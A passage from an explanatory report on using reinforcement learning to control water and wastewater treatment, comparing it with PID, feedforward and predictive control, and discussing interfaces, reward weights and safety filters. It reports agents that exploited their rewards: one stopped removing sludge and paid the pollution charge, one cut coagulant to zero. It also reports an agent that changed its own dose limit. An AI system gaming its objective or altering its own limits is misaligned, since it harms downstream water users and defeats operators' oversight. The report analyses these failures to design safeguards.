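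Four common algorithms were first tested controlling only the oxygen setpoint. Two of them produced no agent that met the limits on discharged water. A third met the limits but swung between very low and very high oxygen setpoints, which would wear out real blowers. The fourth, TD3, cut costs by only 1.8% and behaved much like ammonia-based aeration control, a conventional scheme that supplies more oxygen when ammonia rises.

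The saving rose to 8.1% when TD3 controlled seven variables, and the water still met the limits. This fits the idea that an agent is most useful where several adjustments affect one another. When the agent controlled a single setpoint, it mostly learned a rule that engineers already knew.

### Can instruments measure the objective in time?

Croll and colleagues then gave the agent control of sludge wasting as well, which is the removal of surplus bacteria and solids from the tanks. The saving reached 11.5%, but the discharged water broke the limits. Sludge disposal was the largest single cost, so the agent almost stopped removing sludge and incurred the pollution charge instead. A plant could not run this way, so 8.1% is the better figure for the saving. Liu's first dosing agent failed similarly, cutting the coagulant to zero because its reward left out chlorine.

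Both failures came from the reward and not from poor learning. A better agent would have found the same loophole faster. The remedy is partly to treat legal limits as limits, instead of giving them a price that an agent can choose to pay. But somebody still has to choose the weights for everything that stays in the reward. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) uses the same simulated plant and computes the cost at each moment $k$ as

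$$c_k = \mathrm{EQ}_k + 0.3\,\mathrm{OCI}_k$$

where EQ is a measure of pollution in the discharged water and OCI is an index of operating cost. Changing 0.3 to 0.6 would double the importance of saving money relative to keeping the river clean. No sensor can supply the right number. A person has to choose it, and people who live downstream may have views on it too.

An objective that instruments can measure is not much use if the measurement comes too late. In the invented plant, a bad dose shows in the membrane pressure after 30 minutes. If the treated-water reservoir holds several hours' supply, an operator or an automatic limit has time to act before the water reaches anyone. Sludge problems take longer to correct, because solids build up in the tanks over days or weeks and take a similar time to bring back down. Membrane wear takes even longer to show. An agent can reasonably make decisions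 that affect wear, such as when to backwash, but a person has to keep checking the trend over months.

### When a simpler controller is enough

ENEOS looked for a task that its conventional controllers had not solved, a step that plants are probably more likely to skip than any other. A well-tuned PID controller is hard to improve on for holding a pump at a set flow, and many poor controllers are just badly tuned. *From Step Tests to Soft Sensors* (2026), published by Virginia Tech, reports that wastewater plants often tune their controllers by trial and error, which leaves the controllers sluggish or prone to swings and reduces operators' confidence in them. For simple loops, it proposes changing one input, recording how the plant responds, and calculating the controller's constants from that response.

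In long tanks where the load rises and falls sharply each day, a feedback controller may respond only after the surge has passed through, and tuning can't remove that delay. The Virginia Tech work adds *feedforward* control, which acts on a forecast of the disturbance before it affects the result, and leaves ordinary feedback to correct what the forecast misses. In a controlled comparison, the average error in ammonia fell from 0.31 to 0.11 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, though the error varied widely under both controllers. The combined control ran on a full-scale plant and needed no reinforcement learning.

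Feedforward would also work to some extent in the invented dosing plant. If the river's turbidity jumped from 20 to 40 NTU at 14:00, a rule that adds 0.05 mg/L of coagulant for each extra NTU would raise the dose from 10 to 11 mg/L at once. It would not have to wait half an hour for the membrane pressure to respond, and it would avoid the overshoot to 13 mg/L that the cruder rule produced. An agent would be worth buying only if it did better than this feedforward rule.

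Model predictive control is the usual choice when many variables interact and the plant must respect limits. The controller has a mathematical model $f$ of the plant, which predicts the next state $x_{k+1}$ from the present state $x_k$ and action $u_k$. At each step it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost $c$ over the next $N$ steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$$

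The controller also rules out sequences that would break a limit on the plant or its equipment. It then carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, takes new readings and repeats the search. In the invented plant, looking two hours ahead at 5-minute intervals would mean choosing 24 doses, applying the first and starting again. A learning agent does most of this computation during training, so in service it can usually choose an action directly from the readings.

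In *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities*, Neto, Mulas and colleagues (2025) used predictive control to run a whole simulated wastewater plant with 14 adjustable inputs. The required water quality changed with the month and season; for example, the nitrogen limit was 15 grams per cubic metre in odd months, 30 in even months and 45 in the cold season, when the plant supplied water for irrigation. The controller also had to make enough biogas to cover the plant's energy costs. So having many interacting variables doesn't by itself call for reinforcement learning. Croll's agents beat the benchmark's standard control, but that result doesn't show how a predictive controller would have done with the same seven variables.

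The weak point of predictive control is the model, which somebody has to build and keep accurate. Janjua and colleagues lacked the money to commission one for the Drayton Valley pilot. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) adds that the calculations can become too slow when the plant is highly nonlinear or the choices are discrete, such as switching a pump on or off, and that uncertainty is hard to include. The survey describes a study of batch bioprocesses in which an agent outperformed a predictive controller because it handled an inaccurate model better. It also says that standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee stability or that the plant will settle exactly on its setpoint, both of which chemical engineers expect.

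### Two newer results from working plants

The best recent field evidence is about aeration. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) studied 164 French wastewater plants run by Veolia, a large water company, between January 2022 and July 2025. The plants' existing automatic controls followed thresholds that engineers had set at commissioning and rarely updated. The new software forecasts incoming pollution and sends the plant better setpoints. Because plants adopted it at different times and sometimes lost it to unplanned outages, the researchers could compare each plant with and without it.

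Under full AI control, electricity use fell by 5.4% over the first ten weeks, and the quality of the discharged water did not get worse. The savings were largest where the fixed rules had wasted the most air, which is a good reason to look first at tasks that existing controllers do badly. However, Abitbol and colleagues describe a system that combines forecasts with optimisation, so the savings are not evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. They also do not show how much the plants would have saved by retuning their old controllers, as the Virginia Tech work recommends.

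*Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* comes closer to reinforcement learning, using an algorithm "inspired from the reinforcement learning" to control aeration in a full-scale plant with high nitrogen loads. The algorithm relied on a mathematical model of the process with a reported accuracy of more than 95%. A plant with a model that accurate could also consider ordinary predictive control.

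These savings are smaller than most that vendors report for learning agents, but the Veolia figure comes from far more plants. According to WaterWorld, RL Core's software is designed for chemical dosing, aeration and pumping. All three require decisions often enough to suit an agent. Aeration and pumping also have good conventional controllers, so a plant should check how well its own are tuned before paying for a replacement.

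### What learning in service adds

The strongest reason to prefer an agent that keeps learning is that the relationships between a plant's variables change. The hypothetical feedforward rule adds 0.05 mg/L per NTU because that worked when somebody tuned it, perhaps in June. In the spring melt, the same turbidity may come with more dissolved organic matter and colder water, and the right number may be 0.08. An engineer can retune the rule each season if someone notices the error, but online learning might correct it within hours.

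The evidence from Drayton Valley is encouraging but indirect. In the test by Janjua and colleagues, only the program that kept learning corrected itself after conditions changed. Each program predicted a discounted sum of a sensor's future readings, calculated like the return but with the reading in place of the reward. The readings were ten seconds apart, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the predictions extended about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) ahead. The result covers two signals, the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the membrane.

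This test covered only prediction, so neither program could affect the plant and a bad prediction did no harm. An agent that controls the dose changes the readings it later learns from, and it may have to try a worse dose to find out that it is worse. The test also compared continuous learning only with no learning. Retraining the program every night might have closed much of the gap, and an engineer could check each new version before it went into service.

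Janjua and colleagues called the usual reinforcement learning methods for control "notoriously brittle and difficult to tune" and suggested using the predictions in simple if-then rules. In the invented plant, such a rule might add 0.5 mg/L whenever the predicted membrane pressure crossed a threshold. An operator could read the rule, which would stay fixed while the predictions kept adapting to the river. This seems sensible to try before a full agent, although a changing prediction can still trigger the rule at the wrong moment.

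Applied to a drinking-water plant, the tests give roughly this division:

| Decision | How often it comes up | When a mistake shows | Simpler option | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a pump at its set flow | Continuously | Within seconds | PID controller | PID controller |
| Choose the coagulant dose | Every few minutes, if automatic | After 30 minutes to 3 hours | Feedforward rule with feedback | Learning agent, if it beats the rule |
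| Time the backwashes | Several times a day | Soon for pressure, months for wear | Clock | Learning agent, with a person checking wear |
| Set the safety margin for the spring melt | Once a year | Possibly after harm | Written procedure | Person |
| Replace the membrane | About once a year | Over years | Maintenance schedule | Person |

### Does planning have to stay with people?

The last two rows follow the usual assumption that machines adjust and people plan. The main argument for it is that operators know things that no sensor measures, and Janjua and colleagues say it would be impractical to add sensors for all of these things. For example, the timing of maintenance can depend on who is available to do it.

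Some of this knowledge is easy to give to software, however. The system at Veolia's plants receives weather forecasts, electricity prices, laboratory results and sensor readings, and it moves aeration to hours when electricity is cheaper. Abitbol and colleagues found that spending on electricity fell by 8.2% while consumption fell by 5.4%, so the plants paid roughly 3% less per kilowatt-hour. Scheduling the blowers around tomorrow's weather and prices is planning, though only for a day or so ahead. Software could also be given the date of the football game that RL Core's chief executive cited as an example of an operator's special knowledge, since the schedule is published.

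Bloor and colleagues describe a design that reverses the usual division between layers. A learning agent sets the economic schedule, and a model predictive controller below it keeps the process within its limits. They think reinforcement learning is worthwhile for scheduling when the process and the prices change at similar speeds, so that each decision affects the next. If the process settles much faster than prices change, each decision can be made independently and simpler optimisation is enough.

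Longer-range planning is harder to hand over to an agent, partly because nobody has written down how people do it. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) describes this problem at a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Much of the control system there is already automatic, but higher-level decisions still depend on the knowledge of operators and experts. The laboratory wants to automate more of these decisions, and says its experts must first put their working practices into a form that software can use. On this view, planning stays with people for now because their knowledge is undocumented, which doesn't imply that machines can't plan.

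Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, might get around part of that difficulty. Vendors now offer utilities planning agents built on these models. Such an agent can read shift logs, maintenance records, weather warnings and emails from the fire department, none of which a dosing agent can use. It also has general knowledge from its training, so it can suggest how to prepare for a spring melt without first learning from thousands of them at the same plant. The frequency test counts against using reinforcement learning for annual planning, but it doesn't rule out other software.

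The published evidence from plants is much weaker than the claims used to sell these systems. The results from Drayton Valley, EPCOR and ENEOS are for agents that make fine adjustments. Veolia's 2026 results are for forecasting and optimisation models, and Fermilab's paper describes an ambition. None of them measures how well a language model plans for a treatment plant. A demonstration in which a model writes a sensible-looking plan doesn't measure this either, because a plan for snowmelt can read well and still leave the plant short of coagulant in the second week.

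For now, a utility could reasonably have a language model draft the weekly plan and point out anything in the logs that the operators may have missed, with an operator deciding what to adopt. The utility could keep the drafts and compare them with the operators' choices and the river conditions that followed. This would give only 52 comparisons a year, with perhaps four or five during the spring melt, when a good plan matters most.

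## Should the agent advise, set targets, tune controllers or move valves?

Once a learning agent has a task, the plant's staff have to decide whether it will show advice on a screen, set targets for an existing controller, change that controller's constants, or send commands straight to a pump. A bad command can move a valve within a second, whereas somebody has to follow bad advice before it has any effect.

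### The split as a formula

At each review, the licensed operator chooses a goal $g$, a set of allowed actions $A(g)$ and a review interval of $T$ steps. Until the next review, the agent follows a policy

$$\pi(a \mid s, g), \qquad a \in A(g)$$

where $s$ is the state of the plant and $a$ is an action. The vertical bar means "given", so $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ when the plant is in state $s$ and the operator has chosen goal $g$. The part on the right means that $a$ has to belong to the allowed set, which expresses the operating limits.

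In the invented dosing plant, $g$ might be to keep the filtered water below 0.1 NTU at the lowest chemical cost. $A(g)$ might allow any dose from 8 to 13 mg/L, with changes of at most 0.5 mg/L at a time. With a decision every 5 minutes and a review every 24 hours, $T$ is 288. Because $g$ is an input to the policy, the operator could tighten the target to 0.08 NTU without retraining the agent, if it had trained on a range of targets. Bloor and colleagues call this goal-conditioned reinforcement learning in their survey.

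Limiting the agent's actions doesn't guarantee acceptable water. In a bad spring melt, there may be no dose between 8 and 13 mg/L that keeps the water clear. Bloor and colleagues therefore let the allowed actions depend on the state, so the only permitted dose might be zero when no water is flowing. They also require the plant to stay in an acceptable state with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. Even with a $\delta$ of 0.001, the invented plant could be outside its limits in one step out of 1,000, or about once every three and a half days. Enforcing these conditions is a separate engineering problem from stating them.

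### The operator as the upper level

When software fills both roles, researchers call the arrangement hierarchical reinforcement learning. An upper level chooses what to pursue, and a lower level chooses the actions. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proposed a well-known version, the options framework. An option is a policy that runs for a period of time and responds to new readings throughout. Hanna's lectures at the University of Wisconsin–Madison list its three parts as the states in which it may start, the policy itself, and the probability of stopping in each state. At the invented plant, "run the spring-melt dosing policy" could be an option. The operator could start it only once the ice had broken up, and it would stop after 288 steps or as soon as an alarm sounded.

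The value of a state under this scheme resembles the ordinary one, except that an option lasts a varying number of steps, $k$:

$$v(s)=\sum_{o}\mu(o\mid s)\sum_{s',\,r,\,k}p(s',r,k\mid s,o)\,\bigl[r+\gamma^{k}\,v(s')\bigr]$$

Here $\mu(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the upper level picks option $o$ in state $s$, and $p(s',r,k \mid s,o)$ is the probability that the option ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$, having collected reward $r$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $k$ at 288, $\gamma^k$ is about 0.055, so tomorrow's state would keep less than 6% of its value. This discount is reasonable for choosing a dose that takes effect in half an hour but far too steep for looking after a membrane that has to last for years, so the operator needs a much longer horizon than the agent.

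The operator also resembles the manager in "feudal" reinforcement learning, where a manager sets goals and a worker pursues them. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the upper level gives the lower level an explicit goal, whereas in the options framework the upper level chooses from a set of policies. The plant's scheme has features of both, since a turbidity target is an explicit goal and the review interval works like an option's stopping rule.

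It also inherits some of their weaknesses. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a manager and worker can do worse than one undivided policy because each level learns to meet local goals rather than optimise the whole. Some tasks also can't be defined as reaching a particular state. The overview gives the example of driving in a circle, and regular backwashing is similar.

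*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes a further problem when both levels learn at once. The lower policy keeps changing, so an instruction may no longer produce the behaviour it once did. Software can partly correct its stored records for this, but an operator has only memory to rely on. If the agent learns in service, somebody should regularly recheck what behaviour the familiar goals now produce.

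The formula doesn't specify what kind of thing $a$ is. In the invented plant, it could be any of these:

| Interface | What the agent sends | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A message to a person | "Raise the dose to 10.5 mg/L" |
| Setpoint | A target for an existing PID controller | The dose target becomes 10.5 mg/L |
| Tuning | New constants for that controller | $K_p$ for the dosing pump goes from 0.5 to 0.6 |
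| Direct command | A speed or position | The dosing pump runs at 42% of full speed |

### Advice to a person

Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues designed an advisory agent for the water network of Arlington County, Virginia (*A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT with Human Operators*, 2020). They divided the county into 119 neighbourhoods, assumed a direct pipe between any two that share a border, and used records of 1,816 leaks over five years. The agent recommends a route for water from the Potomac River to the airport that passes through as few leaking neighbourhoods as possible.

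In their scenario, children fall ill and the utility suspects contamination that no sensor has registered. A full laboratory analysis takes at least a day, but the operators can pass their suspicion on to the agent in two ways. They can add a penalty to every route through a suspect neighbourhood, which changes the reward, or remove those routes from the agent's choices, which changes $A(g)$. Removing them is safer, because an agent that faces only a penalty may still choose a suspect route if every other route looks worse. The researchers generated the operators' warnings at random, so the experiment tested the algorithm and not how well people would use it.

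Advice takes effect only as fast as a person can read it and act. If checking each recommendation took one minute, checking all 288 daily recommendations at the invented plant would take nearly five hours. An operator would probably check once an hour instead and lose much of the benefit of frequent adjustment. But no output takes effect until an operator has seen it, and the plant can record which ones people rejected. Switching off the agent doesn't affect the pump, which continues at the last dose a person entered.

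### Setpoints for existing controllers

The agents at EPCOR and in the commercial cooling experiments mostly choose setpoints, as did Liu's dosing agent. Golabi, Erradi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal operation of reverse osmosis desalination process with deep reinforcement learning methods*, used separate agents to choose setpoints and to meet them. In their simulated desalination plant, one agent chooses how much fresh water to produce, and a second drives the high-pressure pump to deliver that flow. The first agent must keep costs down and the salt content acceptable without letting the storage tank overflow or run dry.

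Golabi and colleagues argue that a plant could install the setpoint agent alone and keep its existing pump controller, because engineers can design the two layers independently. That is a practical advantage, though the study ran entirely in simulation. The setpoint agent must give the controller below it enough time to settle. If it changes the target again too soon, it learns from readings that still reflect the previous target.

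Setpoints typically change every few minutes, while the PID controller adjusts the equipment every second or so. If the agent chooses a bad setpoint, the controller follows it accurately and the plant runs smoothly at the wrong dose. This makes the error easy to miss if nobody is checking the water, but it also gives people time to catch it. Operators see the setpoint and the measured value on the same chart they used before, and they can write the limits in units they already work with.

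If the agent stops, the controller holds the last setpoint, which is fine for an hour but may be poor after that. Suppose the agent at the invented plant raises the dose to 13 mg/L during a surge of mud, and its server then fails. The pump will keep delivering 13 mg/L after the river clears, until somebody notices or a timer restores a default dose.

### Rules that act on predictions

Janjua and colleagues propose putting learned predictions into if-then rules, an approach that also works through setpoints. Earlier researchers had used such rules to control mobile robots.

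The predictions need rescaling before an operator can read them, because each one is a discounted sum of future readings. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a steady pressure of 30 kilopascals gives a prediction of $30/(1-0.99)$, or 3,000. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ brings it back to 30. With predictions rescaled this way, the threshold in the invented plant's rule could be 40 kilopascals. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the prediction extends, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With a reading every 10 seconds, 30 minutes is 180 steps, which requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.994.

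An operator can check such a prediction against later readings, which is harder to do with an agent's estimate of how good an action is. But these predictions describe what happens when the plant runs as usual, and the rule changes how it runs. Suppose the program predicts high pressure, the rule raises the dose, and the pressure stays low. If the program keeps learning, it will learn that the warning signs no longer lead to high pressure and will lower its prediction next time. The rule could then fail to raise the dose when a higher dose is needed. The program could instead predict the pressure that would follow if the dose stayed the same, but that is harder to learn once the rule has started changing the dose.

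Janjua and colleagues didn't test any rules on the plant. They also suggest feeding the predictions into a full learning agent, which might perform better but would lose the readable rule.

### Tuning the controllers

A bad tuning constant can do more harm than a bad setpoint. In an invented example, a dosing pump's controller corrects the flow once a second by $K$ times the error, so each correction multiplies the error by $1-K$. With $K$ at 0.5, an error of 1 millilitre a minute shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon becomes negligible. With $K$ at 2.5, the same error becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and the pump swings more and more widely until it reaches its limits, even though the setpoint is correct.

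In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) let an agent tune a PID controller on real equipment in a Honeywell laboratory. Water drained from an upper tank into a lower one, and a pump sent it back up. One PID controller compared the upper tank's level with its target and set a desired flow, and a second adjusted the pump to deliver that flow. The agent tuned only the level controller, changing the three usual constants and a fourth that stops the integral term from building up while the pump is at its limit.

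The software changed the target water level about every four minutes, and the agent learned from how the water responded, without a simulator or past records to train on. Its performance levelled off after about ten changes, or 40 minutes. Over three runs, the controller's total error after a target change averaged 39 with the agent's tuning, compared with 48 for a standard tuning formula and 54 for Honeywell's own automatic tuner. This comparison somewhat favours the agent, because its reward was based mainly on the same error, while the other methods are designed for different aims. The automatic tuner was also faster, taking only about 10 minutes. But the agent tuned the loop while it was running, whereas the other methods require taking it out of automatic control for a test.

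The laboratory's software kept a set of constants known to be stable and could switch back to them if the level strayed too far. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021) built a similar safeguard into the training method in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*. They first run a cautious controller and record its score. During each later trial, a monitor adds up the error and brings back the cautious controller as soon as the total is worse than that score. The loop stayed stable throughout their simulated tests. On a real plant, the monitor would react only after the error had built up, so it would suit a tank level better than a chemical whose effects take half an hour to appear.

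The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) recommends PID tuning as a testbed for reinforcement learning because standard tuners provide a benchmark and the basic controller stays in place. It found that few researchers had tried reinforcement learning on physical equipment, most often on tank systems like Honeywell's.

A tuning agent can run for an hour and then be switched off, leaving a plain PID controller that any control engineer can inspect. Switching off the agent doesn't affect the controller as long as the last constants were good. While the agent is running, an operator can see the constants but may not be able to tell that 2.5 is dangerous and 0.5 is not until there are obvious swings in the pump.

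For a water plant, Janjua and colleagues suggest retuning the controllers on the backwash pumps, since backwashing uses far more energy than any other part of the operation. Each backwash could serve as a trial. The Drayton Valley pilot runs about 34 cycles a day, so ten trials, the number the tanks needed, would take about seven hours. The pumps might need more trials because the membrane's condition changes between washes.

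### Retuning at every step

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, built the PID formula into the policy itself. A neural network reads the state and chooses new constants at every step, and the formula turns them into a change in the command, $\Delta u_t$:

$$\Delta u_t = K_p\left[\Delta e_t + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau_i}\,e_t + \frac{\tau_d}{\Delta t}\,\Delta^2 e_t\right]$$

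Here $e_t$ is the error, $\Delta e_t$ is its change since the last step, $\Delta^2 e_t$ is the change in that change, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The network sets $K_p$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ within fixed bounds. If the last three errors were all zero, everything in the brackets is zero and the command does not change, whatever values the network sets. This protects a plant that is already on target. The protection is weaker when the error is large, because the network can then produce quite different commands by changing $K_p$.

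Bloor and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated reactor that turns one chemical into a valuable second one, some of which then breaks down into a third. Scores closer to zero are better. On a sequence of targets not used in training, the agent with the PID formula scored −1.33, a PID controller with fixed constants scored −1.77, and a neural network that gave commands directly scored −2.08. The researchers consider the advantage over the fixed controller marginal. When they changed the concentration of the incoming chemical without giving either agent that information, the agent with the PID formula scored −1.38 and the direct one scored −1.76.

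When the target was then raised to near the reactor's peak output, both the fixed controller and the agent became unstable. Beyond that peak, extra heat destroys the product faster than it makes it, so a controller that responds to a shortfall by adding heat makes the shortfall worse. The agent recovered only after further training that included the peak. Coagulation has a similar reversal, because too much coagulant can give the particles the opposite charge, so they repel one another again and the water turns cloudier. An agent trained only on moderate doses might respond to that cloudiness by adding still more coagulant, and a built-in PID formula would not prevent it.

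### Direct commands

The ENEOS agent controls valves directly, as does the lower agent in Golabi's simulated plant. Such an agent can change its commands as often as the equipment allows, and only the operating limits and interlocks can stop a bad command from taking effect at once. Operators see a valve move, but they can't compare the movement with its intended result unless the agent also displays a target.

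Switching off the agent is harder here than with the other interfaces because nothing else is controlling the equipment. A fallback controller has to take over immediately and start from where the agent stopped. If the agent has a valve 62% open and the idle PID controller's last command was 40%, a careless handover would make the valve jump by 22 percentage points. Lawrence's and Bloor's controllers avoid this by calculating a change from the last command the equipment received.

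Given these drawbacks, the main reason to choose direct control is coordination. An ordinary PID loop pairs one actuator with one measurement, which works badly when each actuator affects several measurements. In a hypothetical plant with two valves, opening either one by 1 unit raises its own reading by 1 and the other's by 0.8. An operator wants to raise the first reading by 1 and leave the second unchanged. A coordinated controller can do this in a single move by opening the first valve by about 2.8 units and closing the second by 2.2. Separate loops adjust alternately. The first loop opens its valve by 1 unit, then the second closes its own valve to cancel the side effect, which leaves the first reading only 0.36 above where it started. After five such rounds, the first reading's rise is still 11% short of the target.

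Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Plantwide Control*, found some evidence that separate loops sacrifice performance. Their learning agent, a neural network, supervised a set of PID controllers in simulation and consistently beat conventional ways of tuning them. A model predictive controller, which is not a learning agent, did better still where it could help one unit by adjusting others. The network had the advantage when the predictive controller's model was wrong, for example because the reactor's cooling jacket had fouled.

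The poor result for direct commands on the single reactor is also inconclusive. The researchers measured how strongly the reactor's two loops interact, on a scale where 1 means not at all, and got 0.9997. The two invented valves would score about 2.8. Coordinating the reactor's loops could improve control by almost nothing, so the test shows how well each design tracked a target and handled unexpected changes, but very little about how it would perform on tightly coupled equipment.

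An agent that chooses several setpoints can also coordinate them, as Croll's did with seven variables in a simulated wastewater plant. But it can't coordinate movements faster than the loops below it settle. That limit matters very little for coagulant, which takes half an hour to affect the membrane, so a drinking-water plant that gave the agent direct control of dosing would lose familiar safeguards for almost no gain. Direct control makes more sense for fast, tightly coupled equipment that conventional loops have already failed to control. ENEOS chose its tower on roughly that basis.

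### The reward is a treatment decision

The agent's output depends on its reward, whichever interface a plant chooses. Suppose that at the invented plant, cutting the dose by 2 mg/L would save 2 units of cost and raise the filtered water's turbidity by 0.05 NTU. If the reward subtracts 20 units per NTU, the penalty for the extra turbidity is 1 unit, so the agent cuts the dose. If it subtracts 60 units per NTU, the penalty is 3 units, so the agent leaves the dose alone. The decision changes at 40 units per NTU, where the penalty equals the saving.

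Somebody typed 20 instead of 60 for the weight, perhaps months earlier, and this has the same effect as an instruction to accept cloudier water, although nobody at this plant gave one. Advisory mode doesn't remove the problem, because an operator who accepts the recommended dose also accepts the trade-off built into it.

The shape of the penalty also matters. In the tank experiments, Lawrence and colleagues found that penalising the square of the error could give a faster response, but with more overshoot and more pump movement. For turbidity, a penalty proportional to the reading makes one hour at 0.4 NTU as bad as four hours at 0.1 NTU, while a squared penalty makes it as bad as sixteen hours. The right choice depends on whether short spikes are especially dangerous, which is a public health question. Liu's reward treated water at 0.09 NTU as no worse than water at 0.02 NTU.

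Whoever would approve a written instruction to run with cloudier water should also approve the weight. At most plants, that would be the licensed operator in charge. An engineer or vendor can turn the operator's judgement into a formula, and a manager can say what coagulant costs, but none of them should change the weight alone. The plant should record each change with a name and a date, as it would for a treatment procedure.

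Most operators would find it hard to judge "60 units per NTU", but easier to judge the same weight as an exchange rate between coagulant and turbidity. Coagulant at the invented plant costs 1 unit per mg/L, so a weight of 60 means that the agent will add up to 3 mg/L to avoid 0.05 NTU. Operators already make such choices with jar tests. If 10 mg/L gives 0.05 NTU in the jars, 8 mg/L gives 0.10, and the operator picks 10, that choice implies a weight of at least 40. A year of these choices would give a plausible range, although the operators' usual safety margin would make it too high.

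The operator needs to see the agent's forecast next to the weight. If the agent wrongly expects the cut to raise turbidity by 0.02 NTU instead of 0.05, the penalty at 60 units per NTU is only 1.2 units. That is less than the 2 units saved, so the agent makes the cut even though the weight is right. A screen that showed "saves 2 units, expected rise 0.02 NTU" would let the operator compare the forecast with the turbidity meter's reading a few hours later.

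## What keeps the agent inside the operator's limits?

Even with the right reward, an agent can choose a bad dose because its forecast is wrong or the river conditions are new to it. Plants therefore add other safeguards, from simple limits on the dose to equipment that shuts off the water.

### Bounds on the dose

Suppose the operator at the invented plant allows doses from 8 to 14 mg/L and changes of at most 0.5 mg/L every 5 minutes. If the present dose is $d_t$ and the agent requests $r_t$, the control software sets the next dose to

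$$d_{t+1}=\min\bigl\{14,\; d_t+0.5,\; \max(8,\; d_t-0.5,\; r_t)\bigr\}$$

The inner maximum raises a request that is too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that is too high. At 10 mg/L, an agent that requests 15 gets 10.5. If it keeps requesting 15, it could reach 14 in eight moves, or 40 minutes. The first move takes half an hour to affect the membrane pressure, so the agent could make six moves, totaling 3 mg/L, before any reading showed whether the first was a mistake.

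A slower rate would reduce this blind change but also slow the agent's response to mud. To keep the blind change to 1 mg/L, the operator would have to limit each move to about 0.17 mg/L. The dose would then take an hour and a half to rise by 3 mg/L.

These bounds hold whatever the agent has learned, because the software applies them after the agent has chosen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the commercial cooling agent had limits on its actions, which a policy can guarantee by construction, and on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. Even a limit on actions depends on equipment. The dosing pump runs in proportion to the flow of water, so a flow meter that reads 20% high would raise a permitted dose of 14 mg/L to 16.8 mg/L. The bounds also have to be stored where the agent can't write to them, unlike the maximum dose that Liu's agent changed by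 accident.

### Training with a budget for violations

Bounds on the dose take no account of the water. Constrained reinforcement learning does, by giving the agent a second quantity to keep down besides cost. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c(x_k,u_k)\right]\le d$$

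where $c$ measures the violation at step $k$, which depends on the state $x_k$ and the action $u_k$, and $d$ is the budget. At the invented plant, $c$ could be 1 for every five-minute step in which the filtered water exceeds 0.1 NTU, and $d$ could be 12 steps, or one hour, per year. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, an average over many possible years. A policy that kept the water clear for nine years and then let cloudy water through for ten hours in the tenth would be within this budget.

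A common way to train such a policy is to put a price $\lambda$ on violations. In the notation of Bloor and colleagues, with one constraint, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the expected cost and $J_C$ the expected total of violations. The price rises as long as the policy is over budget and falls, though never below zero, when it is under. Unlike the fixed pollution charge that Croll's agent found it cheaper to pay, this price climbs until violations are rare enough. But the agent learns all this from a simulator or from past data, and nothing in the method blocks a bad dose once the agent is in service.

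Bloor and colleagues point out that this method limits violations only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, therefore overstates the method's strength by listing it among "formal hard-constraint mechanisms". Bloor and colleagues also describe stricter variants that train the agent against a tighter limit than the real one, with enough margin to make violations of the real limit improbable. At the invented plant, the agent might train against 0.08 NTU instead of 0.1.

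### Safety filters and shields

A safety filter sits between the agent and the equipment and changes an action only when that action would lead to trouble. It has to look ahead because, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, a system can be within all its limits now and already have no way to stay there. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter, which at each step solves

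$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_{\text{agent}}-u_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in S$$

Here $u_{\text{agent}}$ is the action the agent requests and $u_0$ is the action the equipment receives. As in model predictive control, $f$ is a model of the plant. $X$ is the set of acceptable states and $U$ the set of allowed actions. $S$ contains the states from which a simple, known controller can keep the system safe from then on. The filter searches for $N$-step plans that stay within the limits and end in $S$, and picks the one whose first action is closest to the agent's request. If the request itself starts such a plan, it passes unchanged.

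Suppose the dose at the invented plant is 11 mg/L and the agent requests a cut to 10.5 to save coagulant. A meter upstream shows mud that will reach the dosing point in 20 minutes, and the filter's model predicts that this water will need 13 mg/L. After the current move, there is time for four more before the mud arrives, each raising the dose by at most 0.5 mg/L. The dose could reach 13 from 11 but only 12.5 from 10.5, so the filter keeps it at 11, even though the bounds on the dose would have allowed the cut.

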